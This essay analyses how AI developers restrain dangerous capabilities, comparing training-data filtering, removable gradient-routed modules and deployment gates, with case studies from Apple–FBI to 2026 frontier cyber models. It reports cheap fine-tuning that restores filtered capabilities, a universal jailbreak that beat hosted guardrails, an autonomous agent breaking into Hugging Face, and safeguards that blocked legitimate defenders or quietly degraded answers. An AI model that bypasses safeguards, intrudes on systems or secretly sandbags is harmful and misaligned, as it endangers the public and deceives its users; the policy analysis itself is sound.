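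Maiwald and colleagues found similar results with the protein models they trained. Restoring the missing viral knowledge took at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the about 315 billion used in the original training. The team then trained the restored 3-billion-weight model and an unfiltered one on the same laboratory data. The correlations between each model's predictions and measurements on viral proteins differed by no more than 0.001. Restoration made the 650-million-weight model slightly worse at predicting non-viral sequences.

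If *K* were 1 and *d* were 0.98 in the worked example, the option would be worth 1.5, which is less than the cost of the gate. Withholding would then be the worse choice even if leaks were impossible. This is a strong argument for leaving out specialised facts that few customers need, because the developer gives up little by omitting them.

There are reasons not to apply it more widely yet. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that adding material after pretraining may work less well than including it from the start. Roland and colleagues expect that their result could change if the missing subject made up a larger share of the data. These experiments restored knowledge from text. To restore a skill learned through reinforcement learning, a developer would have to build the tasks and train the model on them, and no published experiment has compared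 doing that late with doing it early. Finally, *d* includes whatever the developer loses by being late, which depends on the market, not the training method.

Rathi and Radford also claim that restoring the content is expensive for an adversary. That looks doubtful as far as computing power goes, since restoring the largest model that Maiwald and colleagues trained cost less than $80. The developer's main advantage is that it can keep the documents its filter rejected, while an attacker may have to find or write similar ones.

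The developer therefore also needs to guard the rejected documents. Someone who stole them and already had the filtered model's weights could restore the capability at almost the same cost as the developer could. The documents are easier to protect than a model in daily use, though, because no customer needs them and the developer can keep them on a disconnected drive until it decides to retrain.

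### Training a capability into a removable part

A developer would not need to retrain if it could train one model and remove the dangerous part. Ordinary training does not keep subjects in separate parts of a model, so gradient routing is meant to confine what the model learns about a subject to a chosen part.

Gradients are the corrections to the weights that the training algorithm calculates after each guess. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the training example, where a value of 1 lets a correction through and 0 blocks it. For virology text, a developer could block corrections everywhere except in a reserved region of the network. The model's knowledge of virology would then collect in that region, and the developer could delete it after training by setting the region's weights to zero.

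Routing virology text is more complex than filtering it out and needs labels just as good, but it can also capture related text that nobody labelled. This is because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption, in which related material tends to collect in a region of the model once that region specialises. The researchers trained a model so that whenever the next word was "California", the middle layers could learn from it through only one of their many internal channels. "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became closely tied to that channel, although the researchers had not restricted those words.

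Shilov and colleagues measured how much a removable region helps when data is mislabelled. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine the Spanish to that region. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the region, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have trained on all 144 million tokens with nothing to remove afterwards. Leakage fell as the models grew, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

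They also trained a larger model on Wikipedia and confined biology to one of the 32 attention heads in each layer, plus 64 of its 4,096 other units. After they deleted those parts, restoring the biology by fine-tuning took 92 million tokens of biology text. A model trained with strict filtering needed the same amount, and one treated with a leading unlearning method needed 13 million. Routing made training on everything else about 5% less efficient. The advantage over a weaker filter faded late in fine-tuning, so part of the resistance may come from the model being slightly worse overall.

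Roland and colleagues developed the idea into GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the main network and the virology module work together. Training always updates the module but updates the main network only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). If the main network learned nothing from virology text, the separation would be cleaner but the full model would be worse at virology. The researchers also switched on a random module during some of the general training, so that the main network would learn to work with or without a module.

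With four subjects, the team got five versions of the model from one training run, one with no modules and one for each subject. Filtering would have needed five runs. The GRAM versions performed about the same as separately filtered models, both on the knowledge they kept and on the knowledge they lacked. Several modules could also work at once, so four modules allow 16 combinations. For example, a hospital laboratory could have virology without cybersecurity. When the team labelled only half the data, GRAM removed much more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did.

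In the team's tests on models with up to 5 billion weights, GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's. But neither method removes a capability completely. In an experiment on children's stories, a model without the module for a topic still predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. Filtering did no better, at 65%, because a model can learn most of what it needs for one kind of story from the others. The gap in knowledge grew with model size, but hacking might behave more like the stories than like virology. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers. If a model developed the ability to write exploits from ordinary programming, that ability would be in the main network, and deleting a module wouldn't remove it.

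Roland and colleagues also don't know what happens to the separation in post-training, which is a serious gap because developers now get much of their models' capability from that stage. Reinforcement learning on harmless tasks might leave the modules unchanged, or it might copy what they contain into the main network. The researchers' scores measure how well a model predicts text, so they don't directly show what someone could do with the model.

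If the method worked at full scale, it would bring *K* close to zero and *d* close to 1 for the developer, who would only be withholding the capability. People who downloaded a public version without the module would get a model that lacks the capability, as if it had never been trained. Removable modules could also make theft less damaging. Each module in the 800-million-weight model had 49.2 million weights, about 6% of the model's size, so a developer could store them separately. A thief who got only the main network would have to train the missing capabilities again. However, any machine that serves the full version to trusted users needs both parts.

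The developer can restore the capability by changing one number in the software from zero to one. This is ideal for someone who trusts the developer to decide well later, but it offers no protection against a bad decision.

### When an option becomes a liability

Fisher's result that an option never has negative value assumes that whoever decides later has the same aims as whoever decides now, and that nobody else changes their behaviour because the option exists. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shared the 2005 Nobel prize, became known for studying situations where the second assumption fails. In bargaining, he wrote, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that he thought of this as the idea of commitment. His standard example is an army that burns the bridge behind it. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information*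 on his work explains that worsening one's own options can therefore be an advantage.

Applied to AI, the argument for omission has four premises:

1. A developer that holds a dangerous capability may release it when release is unsafe, because it is tempted or because someone forces it.
2. A promise not to do so does not reliably bind the company's future managers, and does not bind a government.
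3. A developer without the capability cannot release it, at least until it has retrained.
4. People who know this have less reason to put pressure on the developer.

The first premise is plausible. A rival's release, falling revenue or a change of management could make a developer reconsider a restriction, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether its reasons were good. When Anthropic released its June model, it said that its safeguards were now strong enough, but a company under commercial pressure would have said the same. A future government order could also force a developer to open access to a model, just as the US order of June 2026 forced Anthropic to close access to its models.

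A defender of withholding can reply that the point of keeping the capability is to be able to release it. Sometimes releasing it will be right, for instance when hospitals need help against an attack that is already under way. A developer that never trained the capability can't help them in time. This reply is strongest when the developer's judgement is good, which in the worked example means releasing the capability wrongly less than 3% of the time.

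The second premise is weaker, because a company can bind itself without leaving the capability out. It could store the capability in a removable module that can be opened only with approval from both its own board and an outside body. If each would wrongly agree 10% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly agree 1% of the time. The expected loss would fall from 10 to 1, and withholding would again be better by 2, provided the arrangement itself cost less than that. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because two institutions in the same country may face the same court order, or make the same mistake in a national emergency.

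Apple's dispute with the US government in 2016 is a good test of the third premise. Apple had often extracted data from locked iPhones for the police. In 2014 it changed its software to encrypt most of a phone's data with a key tied to the owner's passcode. This change left Apple unable to bypass the passcode, and the company announced that it therefore could not carry out warrants to extract data from these phones.

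In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple could not read the phone, but it could write a version of its software that let the FBI guess passcodes without limit, and the judge ordered it to do so. Apple refused, and had to defend that choice because it could not claim to be unable to comply. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, described the software in a public letter as "something we consider too dangerous to create".

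Apple estimated in a court filing that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that the order exceeded the government's legal powers, and that once the tool existed, criminals would try to steal it and other prosecutors would demand its use. The Justice Department replied that the burden was small for such a large company, and that Apple was protecting its brand. In late March the department dropped the case because an outside party had found a way into the phone, so the court never ruled on Apple's objections.

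Not having the tool evidently helped Apple. It could argue about whether a government may force a company to create something dangerous, which is harder to justify than demanding something the company already has. The few weeks the work would have taken also left time for a public argument and a legal challenge. But because Apple could have built the tool in that time, it could not claim to be unable to comply, and the government treated the work as an inconvenience.

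A court or ministry could reasonably regard a filtered-out capability as available on request if the developer has kept the rejected documents and retraining costs less than half a percent of the original run. Cheap retraining lowers the cost of leaving the capability out, but it also makes leaving it out less useful as a commitment not to provide it. A developer that wants to make that commitment has to make retraining harder by deleting the rejected documents and any model trained on them. It then gives up more of the option to add the capability later, and it still can't delete whatever remains on the public internet.

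Even if leaving a capability out of training is only a weak commitment, it adds some delay. A manager who could enable a withheld capability in a minute might do so in a bad week, whereas retraining a model involves many people and gives them time to object. Delay is much less effective against a government that is willing to wait.

The fourth premise requires other people to know about the commitment and believe it. An army that burns its bridge in secret loses its retreat and gains nothing. A developer that quietly filters its training data still protects the public from its own later decisions, but it won't deter people from pressing it to release what they assume it has. To deter them, it would have to convince them that no capable copy exists anywhere in the company, which is much harder than showing that a bridge is gone.

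A government that one AI developer turns away can also approach another that kept the capability, much as the FBI got into the San Bernardino phone without Apple's help. Binding itself by leaving a capability out therefore helps a developer most when it expects pressure it could not resist and few competitors could supply the same capability. In 2026 few developers are in that position with hacking. More might be with an unusual biological capability, which is also the kind that the experiments suggest they can leave out and later put back if they change their minds.

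## What each restraint costs a company in a competitive market

Restraint costs a developer money even when no rival can match the capability it holds back. A company that never trains a capability gives up the revenue from it and cannot use it in research or to test its own defences. Its models may also lack related skills that the same training would have built. But the company saves the cost of the training tasks and has no dangerous capability to guard.

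A company that withholds the capability has to pay to train it, secure the weights and control who can use it, and it annoys legitimate users whenever it blocks them. But it can use the capability itself, as Anthropic did heavily with Mythos Preview, and sell it to customers it trusts. Those sales don't necessarily earn a premium. According to The Decoder, Anthropic charges the same for Mythos 5, which only vetted customers can buy, as for Fable 5, the public version with more safeguards.

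### Opus 5 and Fable 5

Two of Anthropic's models allow a rough comparison of these costs. Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training and placed fairly light restrictions on the model at deployment. Fable 5 is better at hacking and launched with much stricter restrictions. The benchmark figures below come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. The average cost per task comes from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, which reports results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

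| | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Price per million input tokens | $5 | $10 |
| Price per million output tokens | $25 | $50 |
| Average cost per task | $2.03 | $2.75 |
| FrontierBench: calls flagged | 5% | 42% |
| FrontierBench: attempts with a flagged call | 4% | 26% |
| FrontierBench: score | 44.4% | 33.7% |

FrontierBench has 74 command-line tasks. They require coding, but many are science and engineering problems, including some in computational biology. Opus 4.8 answered the flagged calls. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered a safety classifier on the same test, so a customer trying all three models would have seen interruptions only with Anthropic's.

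The switch to a weaker model presumably lowered Fable 5's score, since Opus 4.8 scores only 18.7% on this test. If Opus 4.8 scored about the same on the flagged attempts as it does on the whole test, Fable 5 must have scored about 39% on the rest, and the switch accounts for roughly half of the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5. This estimate is crude because the flagged tasks may have been harder or easier than the others.

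Anthropic expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Interventions on FrontierBench fell by about as much, but that figure covers all the safety classifiers, including those for biology. At launch, Fable 5 sent most biology questions to Opus 4.8, while Opus 5 answers most of them itself, so some of the drop on FrontierBench is probably unrelated to hacking.

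Another part of the gap exists because Anthropic deliberately loosened the rules for Opus 5. According to the system card, Opus 5 has the same cyber classifier as Fable 5, with one exception for finding flaws in source code. Anthropic found that the loosened classifier still caught nearly as many harmful requests. It could have made the same exception for Fable 5, so the 85% does not measure what a company saves by not training a capability.

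thezvi argues that keeping Opus 5 smaller and leaving out cyber training is what allowed the lighter gate, though he expects the approach to stop working before long. I think he is partly right, because a model that finds a flaw but struggles to exploit it is less worrying. But Anthropic later reduced interruptions without giving up the capability. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. For biology and medical questions the cut was 85%. Fable 5.1 is a stronger model than Fable 5 and costs the same, so much of the original burden seems to have come from a cautious first attempt at the gate.

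The prices are even less informative about restraint. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same even though their gates differ, and Opus 5 costs the same as Opus 4.8. The Opus models are probably cheaper than Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because they are smaller, although Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes.

Leaving out cyber tasks did no visible harm to related skills. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, Opus 5 scored 79.2% and Fable 5 scored 80%. On a version covering nine programming languages, Opus 5 led 89.5% to 86.6%. Anthropic kept all the ordinary coding practice, which preserved what customers pay for but also most of the hacking skill, so the omission was a weak restraint. Leaving out enough training to prevent exploit writing would probably have lost Anthropic many more of its coding customers.

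The comparison also leaves out what may be the largest loss from never training a capability. Anthropic had Mythos 5 throughout for its own research and its trusted customers. A company whose best model was Opus 5 would have had no such model for either, and no developer has published an estimate of that loss.

### The customers a gate turns away

Fable 5's safeguards interrupted only a small share of sessions, but they mostly affected a few kinds of user. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects results from independent testers in June 2026. Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of its tasks, and the rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Vals AI, another testing firm, found that Fable 5 refused nearly every question about biology or cybersecurity.

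Vals AI also scored the model twice, once with Opus 4.8 filling in and once with each refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely lowered the overall index, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Such a gate would hardly affect a law firm, but it might give a biology laboratory good reason to choose a different model.

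The gate had drawbacks beyond blocked requests. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored its private questions for 30 days, along with the model's other traffic. Opus 5 has no storage requirement. In September Anthropic introduced a system for business customers and told them it protects their data as effectively as not storing it would.

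Fable 5 also launched with hidden limits on work that could help build leading language models. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (thezvi, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Even so, any customer doing technical work had reason to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate. Anthropic soon reversed the policy and made flagged requests fall back openly to Opus 4.8.

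Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is one supplier's impression, and nobody has published figures for how many customers left.

In the best-known case, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models, over a weekend in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first submitted large amounts of real attack code to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on its own machines and finished in hours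 what would usually take days.

Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. Soni and Singh of Reuters describe them as leading American models and trace the attack to an agent built with OpenAI technology. The American companies had a customer with an urgent, legitimate need, and a free downloadable model served that customer better than theirs did.

Running GLM-5.2 in-house avoided the safety blocks on hosted models and kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises others to have a local model ready for both reasons, though it says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. A vetted-access programme could also have solved the blocking problem, but only for a defender who had joined before the attack. Anthropic's programme gives security teams a version of Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, but few companies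 think to apply before they need it.

A model never trained on hacking would have needed no gate, so it would at least have accepted Hugging Face's logs. But it might have misread them, since reconstructing an attack requires knowing what attackers do.

Finally, holding a capability exposes a company to government action. The June export order cost Anthropic nearly three weeks of Fable 5 sales.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

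A filter on training data can annoy customers as well. Stability AI publishes the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text. The company removed adult images from the training data for version 2.0, which an announcement reproduced by Creative Bloq dates to 24 November 2022. According to Fortune (2022), Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users on Discord that the company had to stop people from generating either images of children or pornographic images, because a public model that could make both could combine them.

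Many users protested, some because they wanted the adult images back. According to The Decoder, Mostaque replied that users could add such content themselves by fine-tuning, and that no critic had explained why a public model should include both kinds of image. With the first point, he conceded that the omission would not stop a determined user.

Stability AI wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that its filter for adult images had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users had to work harder to get good pictures of people, although architecture and landscapes had improved. After hearing from users, the company loosened the filter to remove fewer harmless images while still removing adult ones. It then fine-tuned version 2.0 on the newly filtered data and released version 2.1 on 7 December, 13 days after version 2.0.

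Stability AI continued to exclude the capability it had meant to leave out, but it tried to restore a related skill it had damaged by accident. The company said version 2.1 drew anatomy and hands better, but that version also had more data and more training, so the filter change may not explain all of the improvement.

A mistake in a training filter affects more users than a mistake in a deployment classifier. If Fable 5's classifier wrongly flags a question, one user gets a weaker answer. Stability AI's filter wrongly removed portraits from the training data, which meant worse pictures for everyone who wanted an image of a person, including people with no interest in adult images.

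Stability AI corrected its training filter faster than Anthropic corrected its deployment safeguards, although one might expect a training filter to take longer. Anthropic took 12 weeks to get from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, but it eased the biology safeguards somewhat in between. Stability AI had the easier job because it was restoring harmless pictures to a much smaller model and did not have to worry about an attacker exploiting a filter that it had loosened too far.

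### A model of a race

These costs matter more to a company that fears falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how much safety competitors give up when each wants to finish first.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

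A team values a disaster at 0, its own safe win at 1, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger *μ* means skill counts more compared with cutting corners.

The researchers look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se*, so the team gains *seε*/*μ*. It loses *ε*/*n*, because it might have won anyway and now runs a greater risk of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when

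*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If all capabilities are public, the result depends on the best team's lead Δ over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal at *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the most safety the leader can choose before the runner-up would gain by overtaking it.

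The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when *μ* is 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that more enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do. Surprisingly, information does too, and the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Making capabilities public can be safer than having each team know only its own, but only when enmity is low and skill matters little.

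### Falling behind or causing alarm

Armstrong and colleagues did not distinguish between lacking a capability and withholding one, but their model can be adapted to do so. Leaving out a skill lowers a company's capability, *c*, if the skill would have sped up its own research. Suppose that capabilities are public, enmity is 1, and the leader's capability is 1.6 against the runner-up's 1.0. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6. If it leaves out a skill worth 0.2, its lead shrinks to 0.4. Competition then pushes it to take less care with everything else, so its safety level also falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 60%.

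Withholding avoids this, because the company can still use the full capability for its own research. But it loses sales and accepts risks that the model leaves out, such as theft of the weights.

The argument that omitting a capability lets rivals pull ahead depends on the capability contributing to further progress, directly or through revenue, and on rivals not omitting it too. Hacking skill seems to contribute little directly, since Anthropic judged Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research despite the gap in exploit writing. Knowing the details of how to enhance a pathogen must contribute almost nothing directly.

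Revenue is the more serious concern. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote after the Hugging Face attack that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". He was objecting to limits at deployment, but his objection applies at least as well to never training a capability, because a company can loosen a deployment limit for a good customer within hours but can't add a missing capability that quickly.

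Defenders of never training a capability reply that withholding one can start a race. A rival company or government that knows of an unreleased hacking model cannot see how good it is or who might be using it. The rival may assume the worst and hurry to build its own, with fewer precautions. A company that never trained the capability gives others no such reason to hurry, provided they believe that it didn't.

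In the model, alarm of this kind counts as greater enmity. With two teams and public capabilities, increasing *e* from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 23% to 42%. Announcing a capability that rivals didn't know about also moves the race towards the public case, which at full enmity adds nine percentage points to the chance of disaster by itself. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, in some detail, before it had any plan to sell the model widely. It could hardly have kept the model secret while asking dozens of companies to fix the flaws the model had found.

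Alarm may not always lead to a race. In the model, once the leader's advantage is larger than *e*, the runner-up gains nothing by cutting its own safety, even if the leader takes every precaution. A rival is most dangerous when it believes it is just behind. It is unclear how a rival would react to a capability it could only guess at, because teams in the model either know a capability exactly or don't know it at all. The researchers mention uncertain information as a possible refinement but do not work it out.

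The argument about falling behind is probably the stronger one for most companies. The model assumes a single decisive race, but a firm that comes second in selling coding tools still has a business and little reason to panic over a competitor's private AI model. Governments are more likely to see hacking as a contest that someone wins, so the argument about alarm applies mainly to them. Neither argument is a strong objection to leaving out a narrow biological skill that few customers want and that contributes nothing to AI research, as long as the filter does not also remove ordinary biology.

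## What a rival's release does to each restraint

A company that holds back a dangerous capability cannot stop a competitor from releasing it. Such a release can undo the safety benefit of the restraint, because attackers can then get the capability from the competitor. It can also weaken the company's will to continue, because the restraint is still a burden but now brings less benefit.

A rival's release can help attackers or put commercial pressure on the restrained company without doing both. If the rival's model has strong safeguards, attackers may gain little from it, while the restrained company loses customers and its managers start to question the restraint. A free model that few businesses want could give attackers what they need without reducing anyone's sales.

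### The least cautious holder decides for everyone

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why a harmful release becomes likely once several developers are able to make it. Suppose each member of a group can take a step that affects everybody, and all of them care only about the common good. Each estimates the step's value with some error. If the step is harmful, one member who badly overestimates its value is enough to make it happen, even if the average estimate is right. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

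If each of *N* developers has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful release for a good one, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

In the paper's example, the true value of the step is −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A developer therefore takes the step by mistake about 16% of the time. The last column below shows how much the overall risk falls if one developer reliably holds back.

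| Developers able to release | Chance that at least one does | Reduction if one holds back |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 16% | 16 points |
| 2 | 29% | 13 points |
| 5 | 58% | 8 points |
| 10 | 82% | 3 points |

The reduction is the same whether the developer never trained the capability or trained it and never releases it. Omission is more reliable, since a developer that still has the capability may later misjudge whether to release it. But a developer that omits the capability also loses its say in that decision. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that everyone able to take an action should hold a majority vote on it, or imagine one, and defer to the result. They note that this vote may be skewed, because it leaves out people who are unable to act only because they decided early on that the action was a bad idea and never acquired the means. If every cautious developer omits a capability, only the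 companies that wanted it are left to decide on its release.

Each developer could also demand stronger evidence before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when a step is as likely to be good as bad, two developers should each act only if they estimate its value above 0.54, and four only if they estimate it above 1. Under the same assumptions, four developers who follow that rule would make the harmful release in the example about 9% of the time instead of 50%, and would still make an equally beneficial one 94% of the time. If one of the four ignores the rule and acts on any positive estimate, the chance of the harmful release rises to 21%.

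AI companies fit this model only roughly. They profit from releasing AI systems, which makes the problem worse than it is among altruists. They also read many of the same test results, so their errors are probably not independent, which makes the problem milder. In the model, a release is equally harmful whoever makes it, but a hosted AI system with safeguards does less damage than the same weights offered for download, and its owner can withdraw it.

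Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the historical objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted them down. Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers might have failed such a vote too. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that some excess of it did good. The second reply seems to me the better one for AI, because it is hard to argue that developers in 2026 are too reluctant to release things.

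Groups have sometimes kept an agreement to hold back. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the pause lasted until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975. AI developers have no comparable agreement on hacking models, and in April 2026 two of them made different choices within weeks of each other.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

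| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts it to selected defenders |
| About two weeks later | OpenAI makes GPT-5.5 generally available |
| 30 April | The UK AI Security Institute reports that the two models have similar hacking skill |
| 7 May | OpenAI offers vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public |
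| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3, with open weights due by 27 July |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that its coming model Astra may have reached its highest hacking threshold |
| 1 September | OpenAI limits Astra's strongest hacking tools to a small group |

The institute used 95 hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert tasks on average and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Both were well ahead of GPT-5.4, at 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7, at 48.6%. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted the same day that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already available to anyone.

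Judged by skill alone, Mythos Preview's advantage over publicly sold models had lasted about two weeks. But Anthropic had limited its whole model to about 40 organisations, while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to everyone and restricted certain requests. The public version had guardrails against malicious hacking, and Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reports that even the vetted users who got the looser version in May could not use it to steal credentials or write malware.

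How much of the safety benefit survived therefore depends on how well OpenAI's guardrails worked, and the institute got past them. In six hours it developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged, including long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration error kept the institute from checking the final version. In late April, an expert with a day to work on it could probably have gotten Mythos-level help, but an ordinary criminal probably could not have, at least until somebody shared a method.

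The Decoder concludes that Anthropic's extra caution was perhaps unnecessary, or that a shortage of computing power was the real reason for its slow rollout. Outsiders can't rule out a shortage. But the test results don't show that the caution was unnecessary, because the two models' equal skill is just as consistent with OpenAI having released too early.

The tie between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did not last. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, against three of ten for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck. But the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. Anthropic had kept improving the model while restricting access to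 it, so the comparison was out of date by the time outsiders had established that a rival matched it.

Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after restricting Mythos Preview. Competition may well have affected the date, but the timing doesn't show that GPT-5.5 forced the release. Anthropic had already said in April that it eventually wanted to make models of this class widely available, once it had the safeguards. It also gave Fable 5 stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, which a company wouldn't do if it had decided that restraint was pointless.

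OpenAI, meanwhile, became more restrictive. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that three and a half weeks later the company restricted the strongest hacking tools to a limited group of testers and planned to release the rest broadly.

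By then Kimi K3 was also available, and its safeguards barely restricted hacking. OpenAI evidently did not treat a weaker, ungated rival as a reason to drop its own gate. It also had a reason for caution unrelated to rivals, since its own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing costs, so the company was paying more for restraint in August than in April.

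### How soon open models follow

A rival's hosted model still has some restrictions on its use, but anyone who downloads a model's open weights can remove whatever restrictions it has. Public safety therefore depends more on how soon an open model has the skill that the leading companies are withholding than on how soon a rival's hosted model does.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American report, gives three different impressions of the lag.

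- K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model ever to do so, and K3 came out 100 days after its announcement.
- On average K3 got to step 17 of the 32, while the best American models got to step 28.5. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June, got to step 11.
- On ExploitBench, K3 produced no exploit with full code execution in 41 tasks. The best American models averaged 20.

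An attacker who can run a model many times against many badly defended companies may care most about the first result. Someone who needs a new browser exploit would care about the last, where K3 had not begun to catch up. Four closed models on public sale had already completed the network attack, two of them in six or seven of ten attempts, so the skill was available before K3. K3 added a version whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests, and that its users could soon run on their own machines.

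In an earlier analysis, Britain's AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Open models may be closer in time without being any closer in skill, because the leading models have also been improving faster. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a leading model can reliably finish, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the leader can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as a model four to seven months behind can. In November 2025 AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months. At that rate, the older lag of six to ten months gives a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. These factors are crude, partly because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the trend.

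Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October and did far better than K3 on Moonshot's own exploit tasks. The British and American institutes used different tests, so K3.1 Pro's scores can't be compared with theirs, but K3's weakness at writing exploits did not last long.

The lag protects people only if defenders use it. If open models reach Mythos Preview's April level after four to seven months, they do so between August and November. At the start of November, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. On these figures, the lag gave defenders a head start, but it was too short for much of the software that most needed it. The institute warns that capable open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", which Anthropic cannot reverse by restricting access to its own model.

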